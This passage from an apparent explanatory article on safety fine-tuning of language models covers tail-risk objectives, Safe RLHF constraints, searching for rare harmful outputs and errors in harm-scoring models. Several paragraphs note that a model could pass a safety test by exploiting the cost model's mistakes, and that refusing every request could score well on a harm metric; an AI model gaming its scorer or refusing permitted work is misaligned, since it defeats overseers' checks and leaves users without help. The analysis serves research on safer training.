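| Fixed $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each $\alpha$ | 8.58 | 9.21 |
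| One model for every $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model did almost as well as models trained for exactly the right $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ fixed, training on the worst 10% of answers made the worst fifth much safer than training on the worst 90% did, and even the wider average improved slightly.

Tail training may still have drawbacks that this score misses, because it measures only harm, and a model that refused every request could do well on it. There was more of a trade-off on film reviews, where the score measures success at the task itself. The model trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ scored 0.66 on the worst 20% of answers and 0.79 on the worst 80%, while the model trained with $\alpha = 0.9$ scored 0.29 and 0.89. These scores varied by about 0.25 between runs.

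Liu and colleagues ran further experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They offer no rule for choosing $\alpha$ and warn that someone could set it high to make a model less cautious. In medicine, law and emergency response, they recommend restricting users to a range of $\alpha$ values the developer has tested.

The effect also depends on which answers form the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues take the lowest-scoring answers from a whole batch, so difficult prompts can make up most of the tail. Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and average over prompts. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, their objective would give the ten crises 0.1% of the weight whatever $\alpha$ was, because every prompt counts equally. If the tail were instead the worst 1% of all answers, and all ten crises fell within it, they would have 10% of the weight.

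A constraint can cover the tail as well. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the costs of the new model's answers with those of the original model, from the safest answers to the most harmful. They ask for a large enough value of

$$\int_0^1 \max\left(Q_{\text{old}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\, 0\right) dq,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of answers do not exceed. They report that the resulting model was less harmful than one trained with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, and that its helpfulness was competitive.

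However, this formula adds up improvements and ignores deterioration. If nine answers in ten became safer by 2 points and the worst tenth became more harmful by 50, the integral would still be 1.8. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that gives more weight to the most harmful answers, with CVaR as a special case. A developer worried about catastrophic failures would need that version.

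### Training can't punish an answer it never samples

In all of these methods, the language model writes answers and an algorithm makes the bad ones less likely. A penalty therefore acts directly only on answers that appear during training. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to a prompt and writes 1,000 answers to it, there is a 90% chance that the dangerous one never appears, in which case setting its reward at −5,000 instead of 0 would change nothing.

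The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a model that is less likely to give bad answers also provides fewer to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second model to find them. It learns to draw answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ from approximately

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

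where $p$ is the main model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. This resembles the best distribution for importance sampling, which also favours cases that are both likely and bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside it, with an extra term that lowers the main model's probability of the answers found.

They demonstrated the effect with DistilGPT2, a small model that had to add two tokens to the words "This man is a". The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then made little progress. The new method kept reducing it, to a much lower final level, with almost the same average reward. It also made half as many updates to the main model, because half of its samples came from the second model.

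### When the scorer misjudges severity

All of these objectives depend on a model that scores harm, and that model can err in either direction. Safe-completion training multiplies helpfulness by a safety score, so a confident but dangerous drug dose that mistakenly gets a safety score of 1 earns as much reward as a correct dose. A harmless answer that mistakenly gets a 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is.

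With the rectified penalty, a harmful answer that mistakenly gets a cost of −1 counts as perfectly safe. False alarms can also do lasting damage, because as long as the cost model keeps flagging harmless answers, $\lambda$ keeps rising towards its cap and pushes the model to avoid them.

Such false alarms occur in practice. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on a reply to a novelist who wanted a character to pick a lock. The reply said that this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe, apparently because it mentioned picking locks. Pandit and colleagues then trained a replacement on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and it scored the same reply 0.05. But those labels don't distinguish a minor harm from a catastrophe, so the new model is better at recognising harm than at measuring its severity.

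Costs learned from comparisons also share the weakness of other Bradley–Terry scores, which reflect how much raters agree more than how much is at stake. Adding up these costs therefore doesn't give a measure of risk weighted by consequences.

The high-confidence test uses the same cost model as the training, so a language model could pass it by exploiting the cost model's mistakes. The test's 90% confidence guarantee accounts only for sampling error. In the rectified experiment, the cost model classified 96.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers as safe, while GPT-4 classified only 72.0% as safe. The two rated answers to largely different prompts, so the gap isn't a direct measure of error, but it is large enough to justify checking with human raters.

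Tail objectives are especially sensitive to false alarms because they select the answers with the worst scores. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are severely harmful and the scorer gives them all very bad scores, but gives equally bad scores to 0.5% of the others. About 50 of the 60 worst-scoring answers would then be harmless, and correcting them would take up about five sixths of the training. A severely harmful answer with a good score would fall outside the tail and have no weight.

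Liu and colleagues checked their results with a language model that had played no part in training. It also rated the single model about as safe as the separate ones, which won 52% to 56% of comparisons on the prompts about harm. This makes it less likely that the models had merely learned to score well with one scorer, though two language models can miss the same problems.

### When the prompts contain no serious cases

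Even a perfect scorer can judge only the answers it receives. Claude 4's harmlessness training contained almost no agentic dilemmas, so a better reward formula would have had almost none to score. OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety for prompts it has assigned to a safety category, but a vague message from someone who has taken an overdose might not be assigned to one.

Limits on harm don't reveal the gap either. A model could meet even the rectified constraint by safely answering every prompt in a set about recipes and homework, without having learned anything about emergencies. The high-confidence guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them.

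CVaR concentrates training on the worst tenth of answers, even when none of them is a serious failure. If the training data were all recipes and homework, it might concentrate on badly written recipes. Chaudhary and colleagues stress that every batch needs enough difficult prompts, but when crises are rare, most batches drawn at random will contain none. Searching for bad answers, as Zhao and colleagues do, helps only with prompts that are already in the training set.

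A developer would therefore need to collect serious prompts and sample them more often before any of these rewards could do much. It would also help to count how many of the sampled answers to those prompts are harmful. If hardly any are, the reward has little to correct, and searching for rare failures is likely to achieve more than increasing the penalty.
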